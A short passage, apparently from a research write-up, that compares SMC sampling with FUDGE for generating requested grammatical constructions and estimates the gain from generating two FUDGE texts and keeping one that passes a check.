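The grammar experiment is the closest match for ordinary language models, but it did not test FUDGE combined with a checking program. SMC with 32 particles produced a single requested construction 87% of the time, and one FUDGE text did so 82% of the time. Generating two FUDGE texts and keeping one that passes the check could raise that to about 97%, if the checker were perfect and the failures independent. Neither condition would hold fully in practice, but a gain of more than five percentage points would put FUDGE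 ahead of SMC, with two generated texts instead of 32.
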